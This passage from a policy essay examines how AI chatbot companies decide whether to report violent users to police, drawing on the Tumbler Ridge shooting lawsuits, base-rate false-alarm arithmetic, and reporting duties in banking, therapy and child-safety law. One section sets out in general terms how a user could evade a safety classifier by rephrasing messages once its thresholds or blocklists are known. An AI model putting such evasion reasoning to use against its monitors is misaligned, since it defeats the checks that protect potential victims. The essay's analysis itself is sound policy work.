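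Now suppose human reviewers read every case. Under a strict standard, they refer 80 percent of the planners and 0.1 percent of the harmless people, while under a looser one they refer 95 percent of the planners and 1 percent of the harmless people.

| | Strict review | Looser review |
|---|---|---|
| Planners referred to the police | About 79 | About 94 |
| Harmless people referred | About 120 | About 1,200 |
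| Planners missed, out of 100 | About 21 | About 6 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | About 40% | About 7% |

The looser review finds 15 more people who are planning an attack, but it also produces 1,080 more false alarms, or about 73 for each additional planner. If the police stop half of the planners they hear about, there are roughly 145 additional false alarms for each additional attack prevented.

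Whether this is worth it depends on how bad the false alarms are, as well as how many there are. Many people would accept 145 false alarms to stop a school shooting if officers usually had a polite conversation at the door and left. Far fewer would if a false alarm often meant a search, a criminal record or weeks in jail.

The example assumes that all 100 planners reveal something to the chatbot. If only 56 did, in line with the FBI's overall figure for leakage to other people, the looser review would find about eight more planners instead of 15 and raise just as many additional false alarms. The example also assumes that each person has one account, that everyone is either planning an attack or harmless, and that reviewers read 120,000 cases as carefully as 100. At ten minutes a case, reading all 120,000 would take about 20,000 hours.

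The results depend heavily on the number of planners, which nobody knows. If there were 1,000 planners instead of 100, and everything else stayed the same, 87 percent of the strict review's referrals would be correct instead of 40 percent. With 100 planners, the strict review produces about 200 referrals, which is close to OpenAI's quarterly total, but this is a coincidence and isn't evidence of how many of OpenAI's referrals were correct.

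### How well threat assessment predicts violence

In the example, even the looser review clears 99 percent of harmless people. Research on predicting violence suggests this is very optimistic. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples covering 24,827 people, mostly psychiatric patients and offenders. Professionals had scored these people's risk with standard instruments, and researchers then checked who went on to offend.

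The instruments for predicting violence identified about 92 percent of the people who became violent, but they also classed about 64 percent of the others as moderate or high risk. Violence was common in the groups studied, and 41 percent of all the people classed as moderate or high risk went on to be violent. In the invented example, a review that wrongly passed on 64 percent of the harmless people would send the police about 77,000 false alarms.

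The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI's reviewers, because those instruments estimate a person's general risk over years, while a reviewer may have a message that names a victim and a day. But when the message is vague, as it apparently was in Van Rootselaar's case, the reviewer has to make the kind of prediction that professionals with full case files often get wrong.

In school threat assessment, a team investigates a particular threat, talks to the student and others, and tries to resolve whatever lies behind it. In *Guidelines for Student Threat Assessment*, Cornell, Sheras and colleagues (2004) followed 188 threats in 35 Virginia schools. The teams judged about 70 percent to be transient, such as jokes or flashes of anger, and about 30 percent serious enough to need protective measures. The researchers learned of no threat that a student had carried out.

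This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, so the teams may have prevented violence or the students may never have meant to commit any. The teams could also ask a student what he meant or call his mother, which a reviewer at OpenAI can't do.

That suggests sending some worrying cases to someone other than the police. Parents with linked accounts already get some warnings, and in April OpenAI announced a "trusted contact" feature, which lets adults choose someone for the company to notify if they may need support. A false alarm to a friend usually does less damage than one to the police. But notifying a trusted contact is risky when the user may want to hurt someone, because the contact could be the intended victim.

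### The numbers a regulator would need

A regulator could replace several of the invented numbers with real ones if the company reported its flags, reviews and referrals and the police reported whether they found a weapon, a target or steps towards an attack. Counting later violence instead would be misleading, because if officers visit a man and he gives up his plan, the successful referral would be counted as a false alarm.

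To judge a looser rule, the regulator would need these results separately for the people reported only under that rule, because an average over all referrals would hide how little the change had gained. In the invented example, 7 percent of all referrals under the looser review are correct, but only about 1 percent of the additional ones are.

Missed attackers are harder to count. After each attack, police could ask the large AI companies whether their software or reviewers had missed a warning, but the answers would leave out people who planned an attack and then abandoned it. The regulator could also have a second team review a random sample of dismissed cases without knowing the original decision. If the second team often disagreed with the first, that would suggest that a referral depends heavily on who reads the conversation.

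Some of this would reduce users' privacy. The second team would read the conversations of people, most of whom are harmless, and police who reported back on named individuals would give a company sensitive information about its users. The regulator could reduce the intrusion by removing names, limiting the sample, and having the police publish totals instead of results for each person.

### Users' conversations and the company's rules

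Geist can consistently oppose compulsory monitoring and a lower bar for referrals while wanting companies to publish their safety policies. Publishing a policy reveals only how a company makes its decisions, so it raises little of the privacy concern that comes with giving the police a person's conversations.

Yearly totals are nearly as harmless. Nobody could identify a user from the counts of government requests that OpenAI already publishes. A total for a small country might reveal more if the country had only one referral and the local press had covered an arrest. In such cases, the company could give a range or combine several countries' totals. Detailed examples need more care, because a user's family may recognise a story even without a name.

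Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by a law firm campaigning against OpenAI, calls on the company to disclose what it knew in June 2025. Privacy is a serious reason to be careful with that demand, since an answer could involve Van Rootselaar's conversations. But privacy doesn't justify withholding who may overrule a reviewer, how long a referral takes, or how many Canadians OpenAI reported last year, though the company might have other reasons for doing so.

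## Lawsuits, evasion and trade secrets as reasons to say little

OpenAI says it doesn't report more users because of privacy and the distress a needless police visit can cause. Neither reason explains why it hasn't said who can overrule a reviewer or how long a referral takes. The families suing the company say it was protecting its image and its business, which it denies. It might also fear lawsuits, teaching dangerous users how to avoid detection, or helping its competitors. OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly given any of these as its reason for withholding the referral criteria, so each has to be judged by how well it fits what the company has done.

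### The lawsuits

By September 2026 OpenAI faced 37 private lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge in the federal court in San Francisco. Families brought the first seven in April, for five people who were killed and two who were injured, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*. On 2 September, 30 more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued. Western Standard's *Tumbler Ridge survivors join 30 new lawsuits against OpenAI* lists their claims, including negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and negligent entrustment (giving a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it).

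The families sued in California partly because they could win more money there. Their lawyers say in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) that Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and that parents in British Columbia can often recover nothing for the wrongful death of a child. Jay Edelson, their American lawyer, expects to ask the jury for at least a billion dollars.

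British Columbia sued in the same court on 21 September. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said it wanted OpenAI to pay for a new secondary school, among other costs. The local school district joined the suit, which also demands safety changes to ChatGPT, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. When reporters asked why a Canadian province was suing in California, Sharma answered that "the decision not to report happened in California" (Gulf News, *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*).

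OpenAI has so far mostly argued in court that the lawsuits belong in Canada. American judges can dismiss a case when a foreign court is much better placed to hear it. In its motion against the first seven suits, OpenAI argued that the police, mental-health providers and school officials who could explain the shooting are in British Columbia, where a California court can't compel them to testify (summarised in MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The company had filed dozens more motions by 18 September (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia replied that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, 2026).

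Each side is right about part of the evidence. A court would need to hear from Canadian police to decide whether a call to the RCMP would have prevented the shooting, and it would need OpenAI's records and testimony from its employees to decide whether the company should have made that call. The judge had apparently not ruled on the motions by early December.

OpenAI took nearly the opposite position in a copyright case that Canadian news organizations brought in Ontario. It argued that the United States was clearly the better place for the dispute and lost on appeal, according to Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026). The facts differ enough that OpenAI could be sincere both times, but the size of a possible American award probably also influences which country it prefers.

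Florida and eight other states have sued over ChatGPT's safety more generally. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman and several OpenAI companies. According to NPR, it is the first suit by a state against OpenAI, and Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation into a shooting at Florida State University whose accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. The other eight states sued in October, after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

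| Who sued | Date and court | Main claims | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Tumbler Ridge families | 29 April 2026, federal court in San Francisco | Negligence, product liability, aiding and abetting | OpenAI has asked for dismissal; no ruling reported |
| 30 survivors and witnesses | 2 September 2026, same court | Similar, plus negligent entrustment and emotional distress | OpenAI has asked for dismissal; no ruling reported |
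| British Columbia and the school district | 21 September 2026, same court | Negligence, aiding and abetting, defective product | The province is opposing OpenAI's attempt to end the case in the US |
| Florida | 1 June 2026, circuit court in Highlands County | Failing to warn users and marketing ChatGPT as safe | No ruling reported; separate criminal investigation |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | 14 October 2026, each in its own courts | Breach of consumer-protection law | No ruling reported |

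### How a published rule can be used in court

To win a negligence case, the families generally have to show that OpenAI owed them a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable care, and that this caused their injuries. A published threshold mostly affects the argument about reasonable care. American courts often let a jury consider a company's own safety rules as evidence of what was reasonable, although breaking a rule doesn't automatically make the company negligent. If OpenAI announced that it would report every credible threat within a day and then took four days, a plaintiff's lawyer could cite the missed deadline as evidence of carelessness and would have little need for an expert witness to explain the failure.

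This gives a company a reason to write rules it can't break, such as a privacy policy that says it "may" share data with the police. British Columbia is still using OpenAI's policy against it. OpenAI cited the shooter's privacy to defend its decision, but the province points out that the policy in force in June 2025 already allowed disclosure to protect the public. Tom's Hardware notes that the policy left calling the police optional, so OpenAI can answer that it didn't break its own terms. That defense will be harder to make in cases after April 2026, when OpenAI dropped "may" and wrote that it notifies law enforcement of imminent and credible risks.

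The province also quotes the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave. It included an instruction to "assume best intentions", and according to the complaint it had no firm prohibition on helping with violence until December 2025. The province could quote the Model Spec in September only because OpenAI had published it. The company's lawyers may well conclude that the referral criteria, if published, could be used against it in court too.

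However, an unreasonable threshold is still unreasonable if a company keeps it secret. The families object both to OpenAI's threshold and to how the company applied it, and they could make the same argument against a secret threshold as soon as they obtained a copy.

The state lawsuits target a different kind of statement. The eight states' central claim is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. Consumer-protection law is a good reason to be careful with reassuring words like "safe", but a weaker reason to withhold a specific, accurate description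 of when staff call the police, because a state would have to show that the description misled people. The legal risk returns if the company stops following the description without updating it.

### Whether looking for danger creates a duty to act

American law doesn't usually require anyone to protect strangers from another person's violence. One exception appears in section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law that California courts use. Under that section, someone who takes on a service needed to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly. The plaintiff must also show that the carelessness increased the danger, that the defendant had taken over a duty somebody else owed to the victim, or that someone was harmed by relying on the defendant's protection.

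OpenAI scans for violence, has people read what the software finds, and sometimes calls the police, so it's easy to argue that it has taken on a protective role. The additional conditions are harder to meet for June 2025. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge was relying on OpenAI to watch Van Rootselaar, because nobody there knew it was watching her. The RCMP hadn't handed OpenAI that job either. The families could try to show that OpenAI increased the danger. For example, they could point to what ChatGPT told her, or to their allegation that the company tells people how to resume using ChatGPT after it closes their accounts.

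Once OpenAI's promise to the Canadian government to pass on imminent and credible threats is public, a police force or school might plausibly say that it relied on getting a warning. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise OpenAI to promise less, or even to scan for fewer threats. The worst result would be discouraging companies from scanning, because people might then miss a warning they could have had. But scanning less would also be risky for OpenAI, because plaintiffs would then accuse it of ignoring dangers that it knew how to find.

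A company that publishes its criteria could reduce the risk of reliance by also telling police forces that its software misses people and that they shouldn't treat the absence of a warning as reassurance. That would be accurate, and more useful to the police than a vague promise.

### Admitting that a new rule would have caught an old case

O'Leary told Canada in her letter that OpenAI would now refer the account it had banned in June 2025. This was one of the letter's most informative statements for a minister, but a plaintiff's lawyer could read it as evidence that OpenAI had been able to recognise the danger all along.

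In US federal courts, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars plaintiffs from using a safety measure that a company adopted after an injury to prove that the company had been negligent. Without the rule, a company might leave a danger in place for fear that fixing it would be taken as an admission of fault. Plaintiffs can still use the measure for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness, or showing that the measure was feasible if the company denies it.

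Rule 407 may also not protect OpenAI because of the dates. The rule covers only measures taken after the injury, and OpenAI had probably loosened its criteria before the shooting. If so, the families could argue that the rule doesn't apply, even though the change came after the decision they are complaining about. They could also argue that OpenAI had better criteria before anyone died and didn't use them to recheck old bans. OpenAI could fairly reply that improving its criteria doesn't show that the old ones were unreasonable, and a jury might accept that.

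Altman's apology raises a similar problem. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". If the case moved to British Columbia, the families couldn't use his letter as evidence of fault, because the province's Apology Act of 2006 prevents courts from using apologies that way. Federal courts in California have no equally broad rule.

A law could make such admissions less dangerous without hiding the facts of a case. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, American hospitals can send their analyses of medical errors to specialist safety organizations. Patients who sue generally can't obtain those analyses, but they can still obtain their medical records. A similar law for AI companies could protect reviews of which old cases a new rule would have caught, while leaving the conversations and the original decision open to the courts. Victims would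 lose some evidence, and a company might try to label embarrassing documents as safety analysis. But people won't write many of these reviews if they expect them to be read out at a trial.

### What the courts can make a company reveal

During discovery in an American civil case, each side must give the other relevant documents and let the other's lawyers question witnesses under oath. In the Western Standard report, the families' lawyer, John Rice, said they want every conversation Van Rootselaar had with ChatGPT and OpenAI's internal records of the decision not to call the police. The internal records should show which criteria applied in June 2025, what the reviewers wrote, who turned them down and why, most of which O'Leary's letter left out.

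The lawsuits have already led OpenAI to disclose something the ministers didn't learn from the letter, namely which executive is responsible for the people who handle referrals. After the families alleged that Chris Lehane's public-relations side of the company had blocked the referral, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that this was false and that the investigations team and the legal department both report to him. He also denied that political or public-relations factors affect such decisions. His statement doesn't name the person who decided the Van Rootselaar case. OpenAI could have told the ministers in February that these teams report to Kwon, which would have given the families less reason to speculate about Lehane.

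Companies usually hand over documents in discovery under a confidentiality order, and the public sees them only if someone files them with the court and the judge declines to seal them. That is why the order of 3 December matters beyond this case. OpenAI had argued that British Columbian privacy law, the RCMP's investigation and an American law on electronic communications justified keeping the shooter's conversations sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments. She noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it, CityNews reported.

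OpenAI may be able to keep some of the most interesting records out of the case. American law protects confidential legal advice, and the company's legal department helped work out the referral criteria. If lawyers also make the individual decisions, as a garbled account of the Southport evidence suggests, OpenAI could claim that their reasoning is privileged. The privilege shouldn't cover an ordinary business decision just because a lawyer made it, but courts can take a long time to separate such decisions from legal advice.

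Moving the cases to Canada would also affect what the lawsuits reveal. British Columbia's courts also require parties to disclose documents, but a plaintiff there can normally question only one representative of a company before trial. US federal rules normally allow ten witnesses. In California, the families would have a much better chance of questioning several of the dozen or so employees who read the messages.

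A settlement could end the process before any of those employees testify. Eby called it disgraceful that OpenAI had walked away from mediation and said this led to the 30 new lawsuits, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Successful mediation might have paid the families sooner, but it might also have kept the internal records private. A government that relies on lawsuits to get information therefore needs victims who can afford to refuse a settlement. It will also learn mainly about cases that ended in disaster, which may be very different from those reviewers usually see.

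### Whether publishing the criteria helps dangerous users

A company might fear that someone planning an attack will read its criteria and avoid saying whatever would get them reported. This fear is reasonable for some information, but it is a much less convincing reason to withhold the general rule for referrals, partly because OpenAI has already published its own. O'Leary's letter even listed the three details that reviewers look for: target, means and timing.

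American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Because that threshold is public, some customers avoid a report by splitting a large deposit into several smaller ones, which Congress has made a crime. These customers can still deposit all of their money, so they give up little by splitting it. A person planning violence who doesn't tell ChatGPT the target or the date gives up any help that depends on those details. He may still be dangerous, and the company loses a warning, but it also gives him less help.

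Publishing a detector's settings could help people evade it. If a company revealed its blocklists, the score at which its classifier flags a message, or the signals it uses to connect a banned user's accounts, a determined person could rephrase messages until they scored below the threshold. Publishing exemptions could be just as harmful. If a company announced that its reviewers routinely dismissed anything labelled as fiction, the label would soon become useless to them. Companies should keep such details secret, and no one in the Canadian dispute seems to have asked for their publication.

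Evasive users probably learn more from being banned than they would from reading the rule. Someone who loses an account learns that particular conversations attracted attention and can try a different approach on a new account. OpenAI can't prevent this without ending bans, but keeping the general rule secret is less valuable as a result.

Van Rootselaar's behaviour is some evidence that many users won't adapt carefully. The ban gave her good reason to think OpenAI noticed what people typed, yet she apparently kept discussing firearms with ChatGPT. The research on attackers who reveal their plans also suggests that many don't try very hard to stay hidden. But people who hide successfully never appear in the cases journalists write about, so these examples probably make evasion look rarer than it is.

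In her order on the chat logs, the judge allowed redactions of "tactical advice and operational guidance" about explosives and other weapons and released most of the rest. The plaintiffs had asked for those redactions, while OpenAI wanted to seal everything. A company could divide its safety protocol the same way, publishing the factors that reviewers consider and withholding the scores, word lists and account-matching methods. Fear of evasion gives it no reason to withhold how many people it reported, who makes the decision, or how quickly they make it.

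### Trade secrets

Under American law, a trade secret has economic value because competitors don't know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The classifiers that find violent messages may well qualify. Training them takes money and data, and a company with better classifiers can catch more dangerous users while annoying fewer harmless ones.

It's hard to see how a competitor would profit from learning who approves a referral at OpenAI. If Anthropic copied OpenAI's criteria because they were better, OpenAI would lose nothing that its customers pay for, and the public would be safer. Staffing levels and contracts with outside reviewers are somewhat more sensitive because they reveal costs, but a government asking about the escalation threshold rarely needs to know those costs.

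Existing law also offers ways to protect trade secrets. Canada's Access to Information Act requires federal bodies to refuse requests for a company's trade secrets, and the American Freedom of Information Act exempts them from disclosure. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents it requires them to publish. A company with a real trade secret in its detection system can therefore show it to an official, or redact it from a public document, and still describe the rest of the system.

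### Users' trust, the cost of reviewers and the motives the families allege

In their April complaints, the families' lawyers say OpenAI kept quiet because reporting one user would have committed it to notifying the authorities whenever its staff identified a user planning violence. That would have required a dedicated team, they say, and shown the public how often the product attracted such people. The lawyers call the decision "a question of corporate survival". Global News, citing Reuters, adds that OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at up to US$1 trillion. Cia Edmonds, whose daughter Maya Gebala survived severe gunshot wounds, asked whether OpenAI had been afraid of losing users' "illusion of anonymity".

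These are allegations about what executives were thinking, and the families haven't yet been able to question them. Later events allow only a partial check. Gulf News quotes the lawyers as saying the company feared that "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". At the rate OpenAI announced for the third quarter of 2026, it would pass a thousand referrals in about fifteen months, so the prediction was fairly good. But OpenAI published the number itself and presented it as an achievement, which suggests that a large total threatens the company less than the lawyers claim. By then, though, it had been through a scandal over reporting too few people, and a large total may have looked much worse in June 2025.

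Users could also react badly to learning how a company decides whom to report, and some would leave. But they already know from the news that OpenAI reads some conversations and calls the police. Without knowing the threshold, they may think any dark joke will get them reported. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so 200 referrals in a quarter is at most about one user in a million. Most people would probably find that number reassuring, and anyone who doesn't still has a right to know it before starting a conversation.

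Careful review costs money because it takes trained people who read many languages, work at night and can cope with disturbing material. In the earlier invented example, reviewers spent 20,000 hours on 120,000 flagged cases, roughly a year's work for eleven full-time employees. Even if a real system needed twenty times as many, a company that hopes for a trillion-dollar valuation could pay them, but a start-up with a popular chatbot and thirty employees might not be able to. Regulators could expect less from small companies or let them share a review service.

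Cost is a reason to review fewer flags, but hardly a reason to keep the rule secret. A company that can't afford to review every flag can still publish how many it leaves unread. Publishing that number would embarrass the company, but it would also give a government important information.

### Looking worse than a quieter rival

OpenAI has published a referral count and Anthropic hasn't, so OpenAI's number appears in headlines about violent users. The same thing happens to any company that reports its failures before its competitors do. Readers who see 200 cases at one company and none at another may conclude that the first company's product is the dangerous one, when the second company may have looked less carefully or not published its total.

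OpenAI can't avoid looking worse than companies that publish nothing just by improving its own report. More context would help a little. A count per million users would be fairer to the most popular chatbot than a raw total, and a description of how the company searches would help explain why it finds more. But readers still couldn't compare its figures with those of a rival that publishes none. The obvious solution is for governments to require the same figures from every large provider, with shared definitions of a flag and a referral. A company that looks bad because it publishes should support such a rule, unless it expects its figures to look bad next to its rivals' too.

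### Demands from other governments

If OpenAI gives the RCMP a direct contact and explains its threshold for reporting users to a Canadian minister, it will find it harder to refuse the same to a government that jails its critics. Officials there might ask for reports on anyone who poses a risk to "public order" and point out that OpenAI already reports people elsewhere without a warrant.

The danger is serious, but it comes mostly from making referrals at all, and publishing the rule may reduce it. If an official asks about a journalist, a company that has publicly committed to reporting only an imminent and credible risk of physical harm has stronger grounds for refusing than one whose policy permits disclosure for a long list of loosely worded reasons. Publishing the number of referrals by country would also let journalists and human-rights groups notice if many were going to one repressive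 state.

A published rule offers no protection against a government that can order a company to follow a different one. The company might then have to leave the country or keep few records there. A narrow rule also doesn't help a user whose words meet it. If someone living under a dictatorship threatens to kill a police officer, OpenAI has to consider both the officer's safety and what the authorities would do to the person who made the threat. OpenAI has told Canada that it considers country and community context, but it hasn't publicly explained how it would handle such a case.

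### Telling a regulator in confidence

Many of these objections to telling everyone are weaker against telling one trustworthy official body. A company could give a regulator its full criteria, the detector's settings and a sample of past cases. The regulator would check them and publish a summary with the general rule, the job title of the person who decides, typical response times, yearly totals, and whether the company had followed its own rules. Dangerous users would learn little from the summary, and competitors not much more.

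Canada has tried a small version of this by having its AI Safety Institute assess OpenAI's protocols. Solomon told CityNews in April that all options would be open after the assessment. OpenAI was cooperating voluntarily and could presumably have ended the arrangement or withheld particular cases, so a regulator needs the legal power to require cooperation.

If a regulator with that power had visited OpenAI in the summer of 2025, it might well have missed Van Rootselaar, whose account was one among very many. But it could have learned that investigators and lawyers disagreed about the reporting threshold, read the case of the Texas teenager who uploaded a map of his school, and pressed OpenAI to loosen its criteria before the attack. Even with confidential access, though, it might not have recognised that the rule was bad, and might have sided with the lawyers, since privacy was a respectable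 argument and nobody had died yet.

The public would have to trust the regulator's judgement, and that trust can fail even when everyone acts honestly. The Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, human-rights organizations and others founded in 2008, uses a similar method. Independent assessors examine how member companies respond to government demands, and the public gets a summary. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, resigned from the initiative in 2013, after the public learned about mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies. The assessments had been confidential so that companies could speak freely, but the foundation said that companies had been legally unable to tell fellow members about the surveillance.

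The regulator can also word its summary too politely for it to be useful. If the regulator writes only that a company's processes are "broadly appropriate", readers can't tell whether it examined five cases or five hundred. Parliament could require certain figures in every summary, such as how many dismissed cases the regulator reread and how often it disagreed with the company. That would make it harder for the regulator to go easy on a company it had grown friendly with.

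Giving documents to the government doesn't fully remove the fear of lawsuits either. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company that voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government generally loses the privilege against everyone else, even if the government promises confidentiality. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably worry that legal advice they showed to a Canadian institute would end up with the families. That worry applies less to the criteria themselves, which the families can probably obtain through discovery whether or not a regulator has seen them.

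The problem is more awkward in British Columbia, because the province is suing OpenAI for the cost of a school while its privacy commissioner is ordering the company to hand over information about the shooter. The commissioner is independent of the government, but a company may still doubt that the information will stay with the commissioner. A law could settle this by forbidding the regulator to pass confidential material to government lawyers, who could still demand the original records through the court like any other plaintiff. The law would also need to limit what the regulator can do with users' conversations, or a body meant to check on OpenAI's referrals could become another way for the police to read people's chats.

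## Laws on reporting dangerous users

Privacy laws in Canada and the United States allow a company to report a user in an emergency but don't require it to, so in June 2025 OpenAI was free to decide whether to call the police about Van Rootselaar. In a few other fields, such as child abuse material and money laundering, legislators have made reporting compulsory. Legislators can instead leave the decision to the company but require it to disclose how it decides, which is roughly what the Canadian government proposed in Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026.

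### What privacy law allows

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), generally forbids a company to disclose personal information without the person's consent. Section 7(3) contains two exceptions that can apply to a referral. In an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, the company may disclose the information to anyone who needs it. The company may also disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit.

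Under the emergency exception, the company must tell the user in writing, without delay, that it has disclosed the information. This notice could alert a dangerous user before the police reach them. The crime exception doesn't require notice, but the company needs grounds to believe that the user is about to break the law.

The closest American law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts what providers of communication and storage services may do with customers' messages. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is such a service, so a careful company would assume it might be. Under section 2702, a provider may give messages to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

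That exception suits a case like Zhou's, with a named victim and a deadline. It fits less well when someone's messages have slowly become more violent over two months. OpenAI's looser criteria can cover users who mention no target or date, so the exception covers its reports less clearly. OpenAI could rely on other grounds, such as the user's agreement to a privacy policy that warns of these disclosures.

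The Act also defines a government body as an American one, which may be part of why warnings about users in Brazil and South Korea went to the FBI first. If OpenAI wants to send conversations directly to the RCMP, as it promised Canada, it may need one of those other grounds. It would have less trouble sending a name and email address, because the Act restricts sharing such records only when the recipient is an American authority.

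Privacy law is therefore a poor explanation for why OpenAI didn't report her in June 2025. Neither law would have stopped the company if it had honestly believed that lives were in immediate danger. Both laws left that judgement to the company, and it decided that the danger wasn't imminent.

### Duties to report in other fields

Four existing rules show what a duty to report dangerous users might look like. The table also includes *Smith v. Jones*, a Canadian case that allows reporting but doesn't require it.

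| Rule | Trigger | Who receives the report | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on child abuse material | Actual knowledge of an apparent offence | NCMEC, which passes reports to police | 20.5 million reports in 2024 |
| Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety and has happened, is happening or is likely | Police or judicial authorities in the country concerned; if that is unclear, those in the company's home country or Europol | Companies needn't publish a count |
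| California therapists' duty, after *Tarasoff* | A patient's serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim | The victim and the police | No central count |
| *Smith v. Jones* | A clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group | Someone who can prevent the harm | No central count |
| US banks' suspicious activity reports | Knowledge or suspicion that a transaction, usually of at least $5,000, involves crime | The Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN | About 4.6 million in fiscal year 2023 |

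The child abuse law produces by far the most reports, and police struggle to tell which ones matter. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, interviewed people at technology companies, NCMEC and police forces. Officers said that two reports could look alike when one might lead to a child in danger and the other to nothing. Many reports lacked basic details about the suspect or didn't show whether anyone at the company had looked at the file. Filling in a form properly takes a company little effort, so a duty to report threats should specify what a report must contain.

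Article 18 comes closest to the duty that Canadian politicians wanted. "Suspicion" that a crime is "likely" is a much lower standard than an imminent and credible risk. If Van Rootselaar had lived in France, and the article had applied to ChatGPT, OpenAI would have struggled to justify not reporting her after a dozen employees had read her messages and some wanted to call the police.

It is uncertain whether the article applies to ChatGPT. It binds hosting services, which store information that users provide, at the users' request. ChatGPT may count as one because it stores past conversations so that people can return to them. But the EU wrote the Act before ChatGPT existed, mainly for services that carry material from one person to others, and people use chatbots more for answers than for storage. Regulators probably won't ignore the question for long, since the stored conversations are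 what reviewers read.

Article 18 is also vague enough that a cautious company could report any violent remark, while another might report nothing and say it had never formed a suspicion. Without a count of reports, outsiders can't tell which is happening.

In the *Tarasoff* case, Prosenjit Poddar told a therapist at the University of California that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist called the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later, in October 1969. The California Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger to somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may require more than calling the police.

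California later limited therapists' liability to cases with a reasonably identifiable victim. The case of the Texas teenager who role-played shooting his classmates might meet that test, but Van Rootselaar's might not, since no published account of her June 2025 messages includes a named target.

New York's experience gives a rough idea of how many people therapists might report under a broader duty. Since 2013, the state's mental-health professionals have had to report patients likely to seriously harm themselves or others, so that the state can take away their gun licences. The New York Times reported in 2014 that the resulting database listed about 34,500 people, of whom fewer than 300 had a gun permit. Some of the others may have been dangerous without a permit, but the state could do little with most of the reports.

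In *Smith v. Jones*, a defence lawyer hired a psychiatrist to examine a man accused of a violent sexual assault. The man described a detailed plan to kidnap and kill prostitutes in a Vancouver neighbourhood. In 1999 the Supreme Court of Canada allowed the psychiatrist to disclose the plan, even though lawyer-client privilege covered the conversation, but it didn't decide whether he had to.

The court's reading of "imminent" could help OpenAI apply its test. The court wrote that a threat to kill someone three years later, after release from prison, could count as imminent if it was clear and detailed enough to create a sense of urgency. On that reading, the eight months between Van Rootselaar's ban and the shooting wouldn't by themselves have ruled out a referral. Reviewers would still have needed a clear threat against an identifiable group, such as the pupils of a school.

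Banking shows how fines for failing to report can lead to excessive reporting. American law forbids banks to tell customers about a suspicious activity report and protects banks from lawsuits over it, so an unnecessary report carries little risk for the bank. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, found in *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) that police followed up a median of about 4 percent of reports at the banks that tracked this. That figure may understate the reports' value, because they can help an investigator who searches the database years later, and banks have an interest in making the duty look wasteful. But the economist Előd Takáts used a formal model in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) to show why excessive reporting is likely. As fines for missing a crime rise, banks report more transactions that they barely suspect, and the reports become less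 informative.

When a bank reports a transfer unnecessarily, the customer usually doesn't find out, but an unnecessary report about a violent message may send police to someone's home. A law requiring AI companies to report users would therefore need a higher threshold than the banks' rule, or milder penalties for honest mistakes.

### The difficulty with ordering companies to search

The American law on child abuse material requires companies to report what they find, but expressly doesn't require them to look for it. Part of the reason is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. The EU's Digital Services Act also rules out a general duty to monitor.

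A private company can usually search its own service without violating the Fourth Amendment, and police may use what it hands over. But if a law forces the company to search, a court may treat it as an agent of the state. Scanning a user's messages without a warrant could then be an illegal search, and the judge could exclude the messages from the trial, which could help an attacker avoid conviction.

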